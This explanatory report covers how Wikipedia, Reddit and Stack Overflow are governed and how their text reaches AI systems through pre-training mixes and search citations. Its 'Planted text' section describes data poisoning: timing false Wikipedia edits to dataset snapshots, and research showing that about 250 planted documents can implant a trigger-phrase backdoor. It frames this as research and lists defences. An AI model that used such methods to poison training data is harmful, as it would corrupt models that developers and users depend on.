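# Volunteer-run websites as a source of knowledge for AI systems, and how they are governed

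## What these sites are and how AI systems use them

Wikipedia, Reddit and Stack Overflow are user-generated content platforms, which are websites whose users write most of the text. Volunteers also do most of the checking. People built these sites for other people to read, and for years most readers arrived through search engines. AI developers, the companies and groups that build AI models and the products based on them, now also use the pages heavily. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learned part of their general knowledge from these pages and can look them up again while answering a question. A chatbot may therefore repeat a sentence written by an unpaid editor, sometimes without naming the site and nearly always without naming the editor.

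### The three sites

Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started Wikipedia, a free online encyclopedia, in 2001. In a story for the site's 25th anniversary, the Associated Press reported that Wikipedia had more than 65 million articles in 300 languages and was the ninth most visited site on the internet (Newsday, 2026).

Anyone can edit almost any article without giving a real name, and most changes go live at once and are checked by volunteers afterwards. The software keeps past versions of each page, so a volunteer who spots a bad change can restore the earlier text in a couple of clicks (editors call this a revert). Editors also wrote the rules they cite in disputes, which require articles to rest on published sources that readers can look up and to keep a neutral point of view. Administrators, who are also volunteers, can lock a page or block an account. On the English edition, an elected Arbitration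 Committee rules on disputes that nobody else has settled.

Nobody knows exactly how many people do this work. The Associated Press put the number at about 250,000. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind the site, estimated that it had 265,188 volunteers in 2024 in its *Form 990*, the tax return that American non-profits file. It also reported 394 employees, or roughly 670 volunteers per employee. Far fewer people contribute regularly. The English edition has about 40,000 editors who make at least five edits a month.

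The Wikimedia Foundation owns the Wikipedia name and runs the servers, but it does not write or edit the articles. Volunteers and their associations nominate up to half of its board members. The site carries no advertising, and most of the Foundation's money comes from about 8 million donors. Since 2021 the Foundation has also sold Wikimedia Enterprise, a service that delivers Wikimedia content in bulk to companies that want speed and reliability. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Enterprise financial report fiscal year 2024-2025*, the service brought in $8.3 million, or 4% of the Foundation's revenue.

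Reddit, which opened in 2005, is a large collection of discussion boards called subreddits. Users create each one for a particular topic, such as a town, a disease or a brand of headphones. They post, comment and vote posts and comments up or down, which strongly influences what readers see first. Readers may vote for a comment because they like it or find it useful, even if it isn't true. Reddit has no general rule that claims need sources, though some subreddits require them.

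Moderators, who are unpaid users, do most of the checking on Reddit. They run individual subreddits, write the rules for them and remove posts that break those rules, while the company enforces a shorter set of rules across the whole site. Medici List, a site of company profiles, describes Reddit's moderation system, which includes volunteers, as one of the company's operational risks.

Those volunteers work for Reddit, a profitable company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Its 2025 revenue was $2.20 billion, according to *Reddit, Inc*, a page of company data from edgar.tools. Revenue has grown quickly since, reaching $895 million in the third quarter of 2026, when Reddit had 130.3 million daily users, according to Rijo (2026), *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*. Advertising supplied $847 million of that quarter's revenue, and the other $48 million includes what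 AI developers pay Reddit for its data.

Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers that Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky launched in 2008. Users post questions and answers, readers vote on the answers, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. Votes earn users points, and users with enough points can edit other people's posts or vote to close a question as a duplicate or as too vague. Moderators elected by the users handle the rest. This strict checking can be hard on newcomers. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) mentions research that found 49% of 968 posts by new users met an obstacle such as closure, silence or an unexplained negative score.

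Prosus, a technology investor based in the Netherlands, bought Stack Overflow in 2021 for $1.8 billion. It has since written off 68% of the price, according to The Citizen's *How AI decimated this Prosus company*. Stack Overflow sells companies Stack Internal, a product with generative AI features, and licenses its data to AI developers. In the 2025 financial year, Stack Overflow had revenue of $115 million and a trading loss of $22 million.

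The site's archive holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, but it hardly grows now. Users added 1,442 new questions in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, the site's busiest month.

### A knowledge commons

Scholars use the term "knowledge commons" for a body of knowledge that many people share, maintain and govern together. The idea draws heavily on the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems and found that the users of a shared resource can often maintain it through rules they make and enforce themselves. Wikipedia's reverts, source rules and Arbitration Committee look a lot like the arrangements she described.

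When one boat catches a fish, that fish is gone for the others, but a million people can copy an article and leave it intact. The volunteer hours and server money needed to maintain the site can still run short. Whether a company harms the commons by copying every page therefore depends on how the copying affects the volunteers and the budget.

Wikipedia and Stack Overflow publish under Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licences, which let anyone reuse the text, including for profit, if they give credit and release any adaptation on the same terms. Reddit is less like a commons. Its members write the posts and moderate the boards, but the company controls and sells bulk access to the content.

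### Pre-training

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It takes the text so far and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A chatbot is a language model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large number of adjustable values. Most of what the weights encode comes from pre-training, the first stage of building the model. The developer gathers a very large body of text, feeds the model a passage, and compares its prediction with the word that follows. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6, and 0.9 gives about 0.1. An algorithm then adjusts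 the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and the process repeats over trillions of words.

During training, a model learns facts without anyone entering them by hand, because they help it predict text. For example, a model that gives a high probability to "Paris" after "the capital of France is" gets a lower penalty each time that sentence comes up. Facts learned this way are hard to remove or correct because the effect of each one is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes. Researchers have methods for altering single facts in a finished model, but the changes can disturb related facts or fail to carry over to them. The dependable fix is to retrain the model on better text, which developers do on their own schedule.

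### Retrieval

Retrieval gives a model text to use for a single question without changing the model's weights. The system around the model turns the question into a search, fetches web pages or passages from them, and places that text in the model's input beside the question. The model then usually answers based on the pages, often with links. A deep-research agent extends this process by running many searches for one question, following up on what it finds, and writing a report with citations.

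Many chatbots combine the two methods. The model answers some questions from its weights and others by searching, and users cannot always tell which method it used. Even when it searches, the model relies on pre-training to make sense of the pages.

### One population figure, followed twice

Suppose a statistics office updates its population count for Tarnbeck, an invented town, from 8,412 to 9,106. A volunteer who grew up there changes the number in the Wikipedia article and adds a footnote linking to the office's table. Another volunteer, who has the page on a watchlist, sees the edit, checks the new number against the table and leaves it alone because they match. The update takes two people perhaps five minutes.

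In March an AI developer downloads a full copy of Wikipedia, which the Foundation publishes for anyone to use, and strips out the menus, the formatting and quite possibly the footnotes. The pre-training text includes the sentence about Tarnbeck, along with other web pages that still give 8,412, such as an estate agent's guide and a travel site that copied the older article. Each mention of either number changes the model's weights slightly. If the finished model gives the new figure a probability of 0.6 and the old one 0.3, a user who asks in November will usually get 9,106 and sometimes 8,412, stated with equal confidence and no source. If the town is so small that the text hardly mentions it, the model may produce a plausible number that no page contained. If the office revised its count in June, the model's weights still reflect the text from March.

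Now the same user asks a chatbot that searches the web. The system looks for "Tarnbeck population", finds the Wikipedia article and passes the relevant paragraph to the model, which replies with 9,106 and a link. When a volunteer updates the article, the chatbot can give the new figure as soon as the search engine refreshes its copy of the page, which may take minutes or weeks. The answer can still be wrong, for instance if the model takes the surrounding district's population from the same paragraph, or if the search turns up a Reddit thread where someone guesses "about ten thousand".

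The two methods also pass on errors differently. Suppose a vandal changes 9,106 to 91,060 and a volunteer reverts it twenty minutes later. The false number will almost certainly not enter the pre-training data, because the developer would have to copy the page within those twenty minutes. If that did happen, though, the number could influence the model's answers for as long as people used the model. With retrieval, somebody who asks during those twenty minutes may well get 91,060, but somebody who asks the next day gets the right figure. Subtle errors are worse. A number that is off by a few hundred, with a credible-looking citation that nobody checks, can stay on the page for years and reach users through both methods.

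An AI system's answer can easily lose the footnote that let the second volunteer check the first. An answer from the model's weights normally comes without it. An answer from retrieval links to Wikipedia, and the reader has to follow the article's footnote to reach the statistics office. A Reddit post may never have had a footnote.

### De facto ground truth

In machine learning, ground truth is the reference used to judge whether an answer is right or wrong. For a town's population, it ought to be the official count, but the researcher, contractor or program marking a chatbot's answer may well compare it with Wikipedia, which is free, covers a very wide range of topics and is usually right. A site becomes de facto ground truth when enough people and systems use it this way that disagreeing with it counts as a mistake. No one formally chose Wikipedia for this role, and it carries a notice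 that it does not guarantee the validity of its contents.

The trust has some basis. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked reviewers to compare 42 science entries in Wikipedia with those in Encyclopædia Britannica. They found 162 errors and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, with four serious errors in each. Britannica called the study fatally flawed, and *Nature* stood by it. Wales told the Associated Press that he was happy for AI models to train on Wikipedia because humans curate it. But a 2005 sample of science articles is little evidence of how accurate the Tarnbeck page is today, since that page may have two regular readers.

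This kind of ground truth can also be circular. A model learns a figure from Wikipedia, a tester marks the model's answer against Wikipedia, and a user who doubts the answer looks it up on Wikipedia. The figure appears to be confirmed each time, but both checks rely on the same edit that the model learned from.

Reddit and Stack Overflow gain the same standing in a different way, by covering questions that no official body answers, such as how long a given washing machine lasts or why one program crashes when another is running. The best written record may be a thread in which six people describe the problem, and a chatbot then has little else to base its answer on.

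It is not obvious who should be responsible when such text is wrong, or what that responsibility should require of them. The volunteers signed no contract and can leave whenever they like. The Wikimedia Foundation leaves the articles to its editors, while Reddit and Stack Overflow earn money from pages that unpaid people check. AI developers choose which text to use and sell products based on it, but they do not run the communities that maintain it. Republicans in the US Congress are investigating alleged manipulation of Wikipedia's editing, partly because AI systems rely on the site. Some people would go further and class such sites as critical infrastructure, as governments do with power grids. Each of these parties has some influence over the quality of the text, but none fully controls it.

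## Community text in model training

AI developers collect far more web text than they need, discard most of it, and decide how often to train the model on the rest. A volunteer's correction to the Tarnbeck article can affect a model only if it is in the text that developers keep. Its influence then depends on choices that a few engineers make about whole websites at a time.

### From web page to training mix

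Developers get text from user-generated content platforms as complete copies or through crawls, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its English edition twice a month, and the Internet Archive, a digital library, hosts copies of Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. For crawled text, most developers start from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit, which holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Wikipedia.org was among the archive's most frequent domains in December 2025. The archive leaves out pages behind a login, which include a lot of social media.

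*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, describes in unusual detail how web text is filtered before training. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, very short or repetitive pages and anything not in English, which left about 38.8 billion. Exact copies made up 67% of those, and deleting them left 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies, such as the same article under another site's header, cut the number to 9.8 billion. The institute then removed long passages that recurred across pages, which left 9.7 billion documents, under 4% of the starting number.

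When the institute found several near-copies, it kept the one the crawler had saved most recently. This usually favours newer text but ignores who wrote it. If a travel site had pasted in the old Tarnbeck article and the crawler visited that site last, the crawled text would keep the figure 8,412 and lose the corrected page.

The institute then sorted the pages into 24 topics and scored each page for quality. It discarded low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. To set the share of each topic, it trained many tiny models on different mixtures, scored each model on a set of tests, and calculated which mixture should score best. It added Wikipedia separately, using a copy from March 2023. That copy was two years and eight months old when the resulting model came out in November 2025, although the crawl, which ran to the end of 2024, may have included newer Wikipedia pages.

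### How GPT-3 weighted Wikipedia and Reddit

Weighting can greatly change a small source's importance. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, lists about 499 billion tokens of training text: 410 billion from Common Crawl, 67 billion from two collections of books, 19 billion from WebText2 and 3 billion from English Wikipedia. Wikipedia was 0.6% of the text, but OpenAI gave it 3% of the training mix.

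GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 9 billion of them from Wikipedia. Training covered the encyclopedia about three times (3.4 by OpenAI's count), but less than half of the Common Crawl text was used even once. On average, a sentence in Wikipedia was used nearly eight times as often as a sentence in Common Crawl. OpenAI accepted that the model might memorise some of the repeated text because it considered that text better.

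WebText2 made up 3.8% of the text collected for GPT-3 and 22% of its training mix. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), describes how OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping those whose links had at least 3 karma, Reddit's vote score. WebText2 therefore contains the linked pages, not the Reddit discussions about them. A few votes from people deciding what their own subreddit should read could qualify a page for the dataset. Together, Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's voters wrote or selected 4.4% of the text and 25% of the training mix.

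*The Pile* (2021), an open dataset, copied the method of choosing pages by their net upvotes on Reddit, and Microsoft and Nvidia used it to help train a much larger model. Their paper, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), reports that pages selected by Reddit votes made up 19.3% of the training mix, Stack Exchange 5.7% and Wikipedia 4.8%.

### Open training sets in 2025 and 2026

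Wikipedia's share of a large open training mix today looks negligible. Olmo 3's pre-training mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many as GPT-3 trained on, and 76% of them come from Common Crawl. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supply 2.5 billion tokens, or 0.04%. *SwaFlow* (2026) reused the mix in November, recounted it with its own method, and found the same share.

The 0.04% leaves out Wikipedia articles that came in with the crawl, pages that borrowed from them, and a second, shorter stage of training. The Allen Institute keeps small but valuable sources for this stage, which it calls midtraining, because they would be lost among trillions of other tokens. According to *Olmo 3*, 3.0% of the 100 billion midtraining tokens were questions and answers written by a language model from Wikipedia passages. Another 5.9% were multiple-choice questions that a different model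 had made from Reddit threads on academic subjects. Olmo 3 was therefore trained on more text derived from Wikipedia in the short stage (3 billion tokens) than text from Wikipedia itself in the long one. Its predecessor, OLMo 2, was midtrained on the plain articles. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up between 3.6% and 7.1% of the midtraining samples that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) tabulates.

Developers who restrict themselves to openly licensed text rely far more on volunteer communities. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, used only such text, partly to avoid the dispute over whether training on copyrighted text is fair use. Stack Exchange supplied 13.5% of their training mix and Wikimedia's sites 8.6%, after the text from each was repeated six times. Their models, with 7 billion parameters (weights), performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of that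 size, which Meta had trained on a similar number of tokens of unlicensed text. Reliance on volunteer text also varies with language. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian-Portuguese model trained on only three sources, one of which was the Portuguese Wikipedia. *OPEN-1B* (2026), by contrast, lists about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them web data, and no separate copy of Wikipedia.

| Training mix | Wikipedia and sister sites | Other community sources listed | Source |
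|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3% | Pages picked by Reddit votes, 22% | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, 2022 | 4.8% | Pages picked by Reddit votes, 19.3%; Stack Exchange, 5.7% | *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* |
| Common Pile, 2025 | 8.6% | Stack Exchange, 13.5% | Kandpal and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 pre-training, 2025 | 0.04% | None | *Olmo 3* |
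| Olmo 3 midtraining, 2025 | 3.0%, rewritten | Rewritten Reddit threads, 5.9% | *Olmo 3* |
| OPEN-1B, 2026 | None listed separately | None | *OPEN-1B* |

The companies behind the most popular chatbots publish nothing comparable. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that developers of proprietary models usually share basics such as the total number of tokens or the main sources, but keep the detailed make-up private. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what share of the training data behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini comes from Wikipedia or Reddit, and applying Olmo's 0.04% or GPT-3's 3% to them would be a guess.

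Developers who let people download their models often disclose little more about their training data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents for 41 such releases against 24 criteria. For 27 of them, the developer had released the weights but little of the data or code, and none of the 27 met the criterion for describing the data's make-up by subject or type. Meta named the sources and proportions for Llama 1 but gave only broader descriptions for later versions. Across 24 comparisons between one release and the next, Islam and Zaman counted 38 disclosures lost and 28 gained. Some documents that failed a criterion still gave partial information.

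Developers can document the sources of even very large training sets. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 27 trillion tokens and published a count for each source in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*.

### Community judgement as a filter and an answer key

Community judgement also affects which other pages get into the training text. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered Common Crawl by how closely each page resembled collections it considered good, including WebText2 and Wikipedia. Such a filter is a small program that learns from examples of good and ordinary text, then scores every other page by which group it resembles more.

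The quality filter for Olmo 3 used ELI5, a set of questions and answers from the subreddit Explain Like I'm Five, and several collections of chatbot conversations as examples of good text. It used a 30-gigabyte sample of web text as ordinary examples. The Allen Institute used the filter's scores to decide which pages to drop and which to repeat, so the way people answer questions in one subreddit had some influence on which manuals, blogs and news stories Olmo 3 learned from. The filter responds only to wording, so a fluent page that gives the wrong population for a place will score about as well as one that gives the right number.

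Wikipedia also supplies the answers for many tests. SQuAD, a standard reading test, and DROP, a harder one, both ask questions about Wikipedia passages. Such tests are less reliable when the model was trained on the same text. OpenAI left out four Wikipedia-related tests when evaluating GPT-3 because the training text contained them in full. It also tried to remove text that overlapped with the other tests, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much.

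The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 on question-and-answer text generated from Wikipedia, which raised the model's scores mainly on SQuAD, DROP and a third reading test. The institute modelled its instructions for generating the text on those given to the people who write such tests, and it removed text that overlapped with the tests. Part of the gain may still just reflect training on the same kind of passage.

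*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on subjects that have Wikipedia articles and found that they could recall about half, with recall measured by agreement with Wikipedia. None of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman audited fully reported how much the training text overlapped with the tests, so readers usually can't tell whether a high score comes from memory or skill.

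### Experiments that take text away

The cleanest way to measure how much a model gains from Wikipedia would be to train the same large model twice, once with Wikipedia and once without any of its articles or copies of them. That would be expensive, and finding every copy would itself take substantial research. The experiments below remove smaller pieces of text.

*Rewriting History* (2025) examines the effect of deleting or adding pre-training documents relevant to particular facts. Adding documents generally helped the model learn a fact, and deleting them generally hindered it. However, the model learned some facts even after the deletions and failed to learn others despite the extra documents.

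In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers studied whether a model can carry facts over from English into another language, such as Persian. To test this, they had to remove each fact from the training text in the second language. Deleting only the text in which the subject and the answer appeared together was not enough, so they also deleted other text that mentioned the subject. When they deleted a similar amount of text at random but kept the evidence for the facts, accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy depended mainly on whether the facts were still there, so a source with 0.04% of the tokens could matter a lot for facts that appear nowhere else.

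*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to remove what a model learned from single Wikipedia articles. The researchers trained a model with a billion parameters on about 6 million articles, seven times over, using a design that allows this kind of deletion. They had to account for facts that the model could still infer from general knowledge or from the most similar remaining article. Other Wikipedia articles and other websites repeat much of the same information, so removing one article often removes only part of what it contained.

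The Allen Institute ran the opposite experiment and added community text. It trained Olmo 3 further on 10 billion tokens, half from rewritten Reddit threads and half from web pages, and compared it with a version trained on the same amount of text from web pages alone. The Reddit version scored a little over 2 points higher on multiple-choice questions outside science and mathematics. Text generated from Wikipedia added nearly 2 points on a group of question-answering tests. But question-and-answer pairs generated from ordinary web pages added 1.9 points on the multiple-choice questions and 1.5 on the question-answering tests, against a slightly different baseline. Most of the gain seems to come from the question-and-answer format rather than from Reddit or Wikipedia in particular.

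So a model probably depends least on Wikipedia for facts that many sites repeat, and most for facts about places like Tarnbeck. This is an inference from experiments with small models and partial deletions, not a measurement of the largest models. The experiments also hold the rest of the web fixed, but many other pages took their facts from Wikipedia and would gradually go out of date too if its volunteers stopped working.

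### Planted text

Wikipedia's published copy keeps whatever a page contained when the copy was made, even if a volunteer reverts a false edit an hour later. A false edit that lasts twenty minutes is unlikely to reach a training set by luck, but someone who times the edit to the copying has better odds. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) analysed 18 months of past edits and found that about a third of reverts took longer than an hour. They estimated that false edits could have got into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%.

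They made no edits and told researchers at Wikimedia before publishing. Their figure estimates how much someone would have the opportunity to change. They did not expect anyone to reach it, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks suspicious addresses. The estimate also relies on the best timing, chosen with hindsight. On the other hand, it assumes only one attempt per article, and someone who cared about a few particular pages could try again.

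*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) undermined the idea that the size of modern training sets gives some protection against false text. For example, if 6.5% of the Wikipedia text in Olmo 3's pre-training mix were false, that would still be under 0.003% of the whole mix. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents in the training text. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

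A poisoning attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Larger models train on more text but also need fewer examples to learn something, and the two effects seem roughly to cancel out.

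Making a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase is a narrow effect, very different from teaching it a false fact. The trigger phrase hardly appears elsewhere in the training text, so nothing there contradicts the planted documents. A false population figure has to compete with every page that gives the right one. There are many such pages for a well-known fact, but there may be only three for Tarnbeck's population. Souly and colleagues did not test false facts, nor any model above 13 billion parameters in their main experiments.

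They also did not test whether the effect survives the further training that turns a pre-trained model into a chatbot, and earlier studies of that question are inconclusive. In a separate experiment, a planted habit of switching from English to German slowly weakened as the model continued training on clean text. (Planting text for chatbots to find when they search the web requires no training run, so none of these limits apply to it.)

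Data publishers can make it harder to time a malicious edit just before a copy is made. Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order over a longer period, which would protect about 89.5% of them if the process took 24 hours. A more thorough option is to hold each copy for a day and apply any reverts trusted editors make in that time. By their estimate, volunteers revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would cut the surviving vandalism by a factor of five. Publishers can also release a digital fingerprint of each file, which lets developers check that it hasn't been altered since. Six of the ten image datasets in the study adopted fingerprints after the researchers' warning, but a fingerprint can't detect a false edit made before the copy.

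Developers can also defend their models by filtering the text before training, testing the finished model for planted behaviour, or training it further on clean text. Souly and colleagues treat all three as open research problems, partly because a defence now has to catch a few hundred documents among billions.

A day's delay helps only if somebody notices the edit within a day. People are less likely to notice edits on pages with few regular readers or in language editions with few moderators. Carlini and colleagues found that 22 of the 35 non-English editions they analysed were easier to poison than the English one. Training sets for those languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

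## Community pages in AI search and research agents

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat false text from a page the same day it is posted. The harm depends on which pages the search returns and how much of each page the model uses.

### From question to cited answer

When someone asks a chatbot whether Tarnbeck is growing and whether it would be a good place to retire, the system first has to decide whether to search. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, reported that ChatGPT gave most of its answers to logged-out free users without searching. The data came from Ahrefs, a company that sells marketing software.

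If the system does search, a language model rewrites the question as several queries, perhaps "Tarnbeck population", "Tarnbeck house prices" and "retiring to Tarnbeck". For each query, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages with a short extract, or snippet, from each. A typical snippet is about 25 words long, according to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026). Some systems use only the snippets, and others open the pages. Reddit blocks simple automated requests, so a system that relies on them sees only the snippet of a Reddit thread.

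The search usually returns more text than the system will use. A second program then ranks the results by relevance and credibility, according to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), and the highest-ranked passages go to the language model. Length limits cut the text further. A discussion thread about retirement that answers the question directly can be kept when a table from the statistics office is dropped.

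Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches links. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer as a series of sentences, each with its own cited pages, or none. The system may therefore retrieve a page without citing it, or cite a page but take almost nothing from it. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI summaries with the pages they cited. Wikipedia's text was over-represented in the summaries, while text from social media and forums was under-represented by up to 22 percentage points.

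A deep-research agent repeats these steps many times. The repetition helps protect against a single bad page only if the searches return different pages.

### Which sites AI systems cite

Outsiders can rarely see which pages a commercial system retrieved, so most measurements count the links in its answers. The results depend heavily on whether a study reports the share of answers that link to a site or the site's share of all links. If every answer has ten links and one of them goes to Wikipedia, Wikipedia appears in 100% of answers but receives 10% of links.

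Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions that people had asked about politics, health and the environment. Wikipedia received 3.6% of all citations, more than any other site, and Reddit received 1.6%. Among the 25 most-cited sites, government sites together received about twice as many citations as Wikipedia. Most of the cited sites appeared only once. A detection program classified as machine-written about 16% of the cited pages it could read, including some Reddit pages.

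Liu and colleagues asked ten AI search services 120 questions in March 2026, about half of them in Chinese. Wikipedia was ChatGPT's most-cited site, with 3.2% of citations, or only about 48 links. Reddit was the most cited on Google's AI search and Grok, and YouTube on Perplexity. Chinese services rarely cited any of these sites. Wenxin, owned by the Chinese search company Baidu, gave 20% of its citations to Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform. On each of the ten services, at least six of the ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish.

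Huang and colleagues used 11,000 older Google searches and found that AI search relied much more on Wikipedia. An OpenAI model with web search cited it for 49% of the questions, and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cited it for 28%. Google produced an overview for only 58% of the questions, which may explain part of the gap. The questions favour Wikipedia because the Google researchers who compiled them kept only searches that had a Wikipedia page among the top results. Social media and forums supplied 0.1% of the OpenAI model's citations and 8.5% of Google's. The OpenAI model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so its figures are only a rough guide to ChatGPT today.

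Community sites receive a larger share of citations on some services when users ask about products and companies. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) counted 396,188 citations over 90 days and found that Reddit alone received 13% of Gemini's citations, while 64% of ChatGPT's went to companies' own websites. Gemini cited ten pages per answer and ChatGPT two. *User First Intelligence* (2026) used Ahrefs data and found that video and community sites received roughly a quarter of the citations in Google's AI Overviews. That category includes YouTube, LinkedIn and GitHub as well as Reddit and Stack Overflow.

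Marketing firms publish much larger samples, but their figures need more care. Many of these firms sell answer-engine optimisation or tools for it, so they benefit when clients believe that a particular site matters. Similarweb's *The Most Cited Domains by LLMs* reports that Wikipedia and Reddit each received about 12 to 13% of ChatGPT's US citations in January and February 2026. For Wikipedia, that is roughly four times the share Liu and colleagues found a month later. Most of the difference probably comes from the questions, since half of those Liu and colleagues used were in Chinese and Similarweb looked only at the United States.

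Small samples can also produce unreliable rankings. The public relations firm 5WPR replaced a study from May 2026 with a new version and warned readers not to compare the two. In 5WPR's *Citation Source Audit Q1 2026* (2026), the US National Institutes of Health ranked first among the tracked sites with 25 of 275 answers, and Forbes ranked second with 24. The firm acknowledged that neither could be called the leader.

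| Who counted | Product and date | Wikipedia's share of citations | Reddit's share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Four chatbots together, published May 2026 | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | ChatGPT, March 2026 | 3.2% | 3.2% or less |
| Similarweb | ChatGPT in the US, January and February 2026 | 12–13% | 12–13% |
| *What Drives AI Citations?* | Gemini, published October 2026 | – | 13% |

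These shares can change within days. Reddit received an average of 3.83% of ChatGPT Search's citations between 18 July and 7 August 2026, and 0.52% in the days after 14 August, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026), which used figures from Promptwatch, a firm that tracks how often AI systems mention brands. Over the same period, Reddit's citations fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and by 31% in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. Reddit told Axios that the drop had no meaningful effect on its business because language models bring it little traffic.

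Nobody outside OpenAI has established why Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations fell. Promptwatch suspected a change in how ChatGPT selects sources but could not rule out a fault in its own data collection. Southern (2026), in *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained*, found that the usual explanation did not settle the cause. ChatGPT still used Reddit after the drop. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name*, described a case in which it searched one subreddit over a ten-year window, and six of its eight citations were to that subreddit.

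Semrush, another marketing software company, followed more than 230,000 prompts over 13 weeks and found an earlier drop in mid-September 2025. ChatGPT's citations of both Reddit and Wikipedia fell sharply, although they remained its two most-cited sites. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's citations of some major professional publishers also fell, by up to 90%, while their Google rankings held steady.

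Wikipedia and Reddit are among the most-cited sites on several services, but they usually receive only a small share of all citations. A service that gives a site 2 or 3% of its citations on average could still rely heavily on a few of that site's pages for certain subjects.

### Pages that keep coming back

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech looked for this kind of reliance by giving 176 questions to three deep-research agents whose code is public: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google results and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The questions covered 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet contract, choosing antivirus software or finding a Mexican restaurant in Austin. Within each topic, most questions were rewordings of the same few requests.

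The researchers also put the questions to two commercial products, OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research, but could see only the pages cited in their reports. They chose topics where people often want advice from other users and someone could profit from manipulation, so the results do not represent web searches in general.

Pages written by users made up 16.7% of what Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% for STORM and 23.4% for OmniThink. The researchers counted pages from eight sites: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. Reddit supplied between 54% and 71% of these pages. Wikipedia and four of the other sites together made up at most 1.6% of all the pages any agent retrieved. The study is therefore mainly about Reddit and, to a lesser extent, YouTube and Facebook.

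Of the two commercial products, Gemini Deep Research cited user-written pages far more often on the same questions. Such pages received 623 of its 5,157 citations (12.1%), while OpenAI Deep Research cited them three times in 748 citations (0.4%). OpenAI's reports cited only about four pages each, compared with 29 for Gemini, and may have drawn on community pages without citing them. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that reliance on community pages is partly the developer's choice.

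To find out whether the same pages kept coming back, the researchers measured recurrence. The recurrence of a page is the share of questions in a topic group for which the agent retrieves it:

recurrence = (questions in the group that return the page) ÷ (all questions in the group)

OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, so the video's recurrence was 11 ÷ 11, or 1. A page retrieved for 3 of the 11 would have a recurrence of about 0.27. The measure doesn't account for how high the page ranked or whether the agent cited it.

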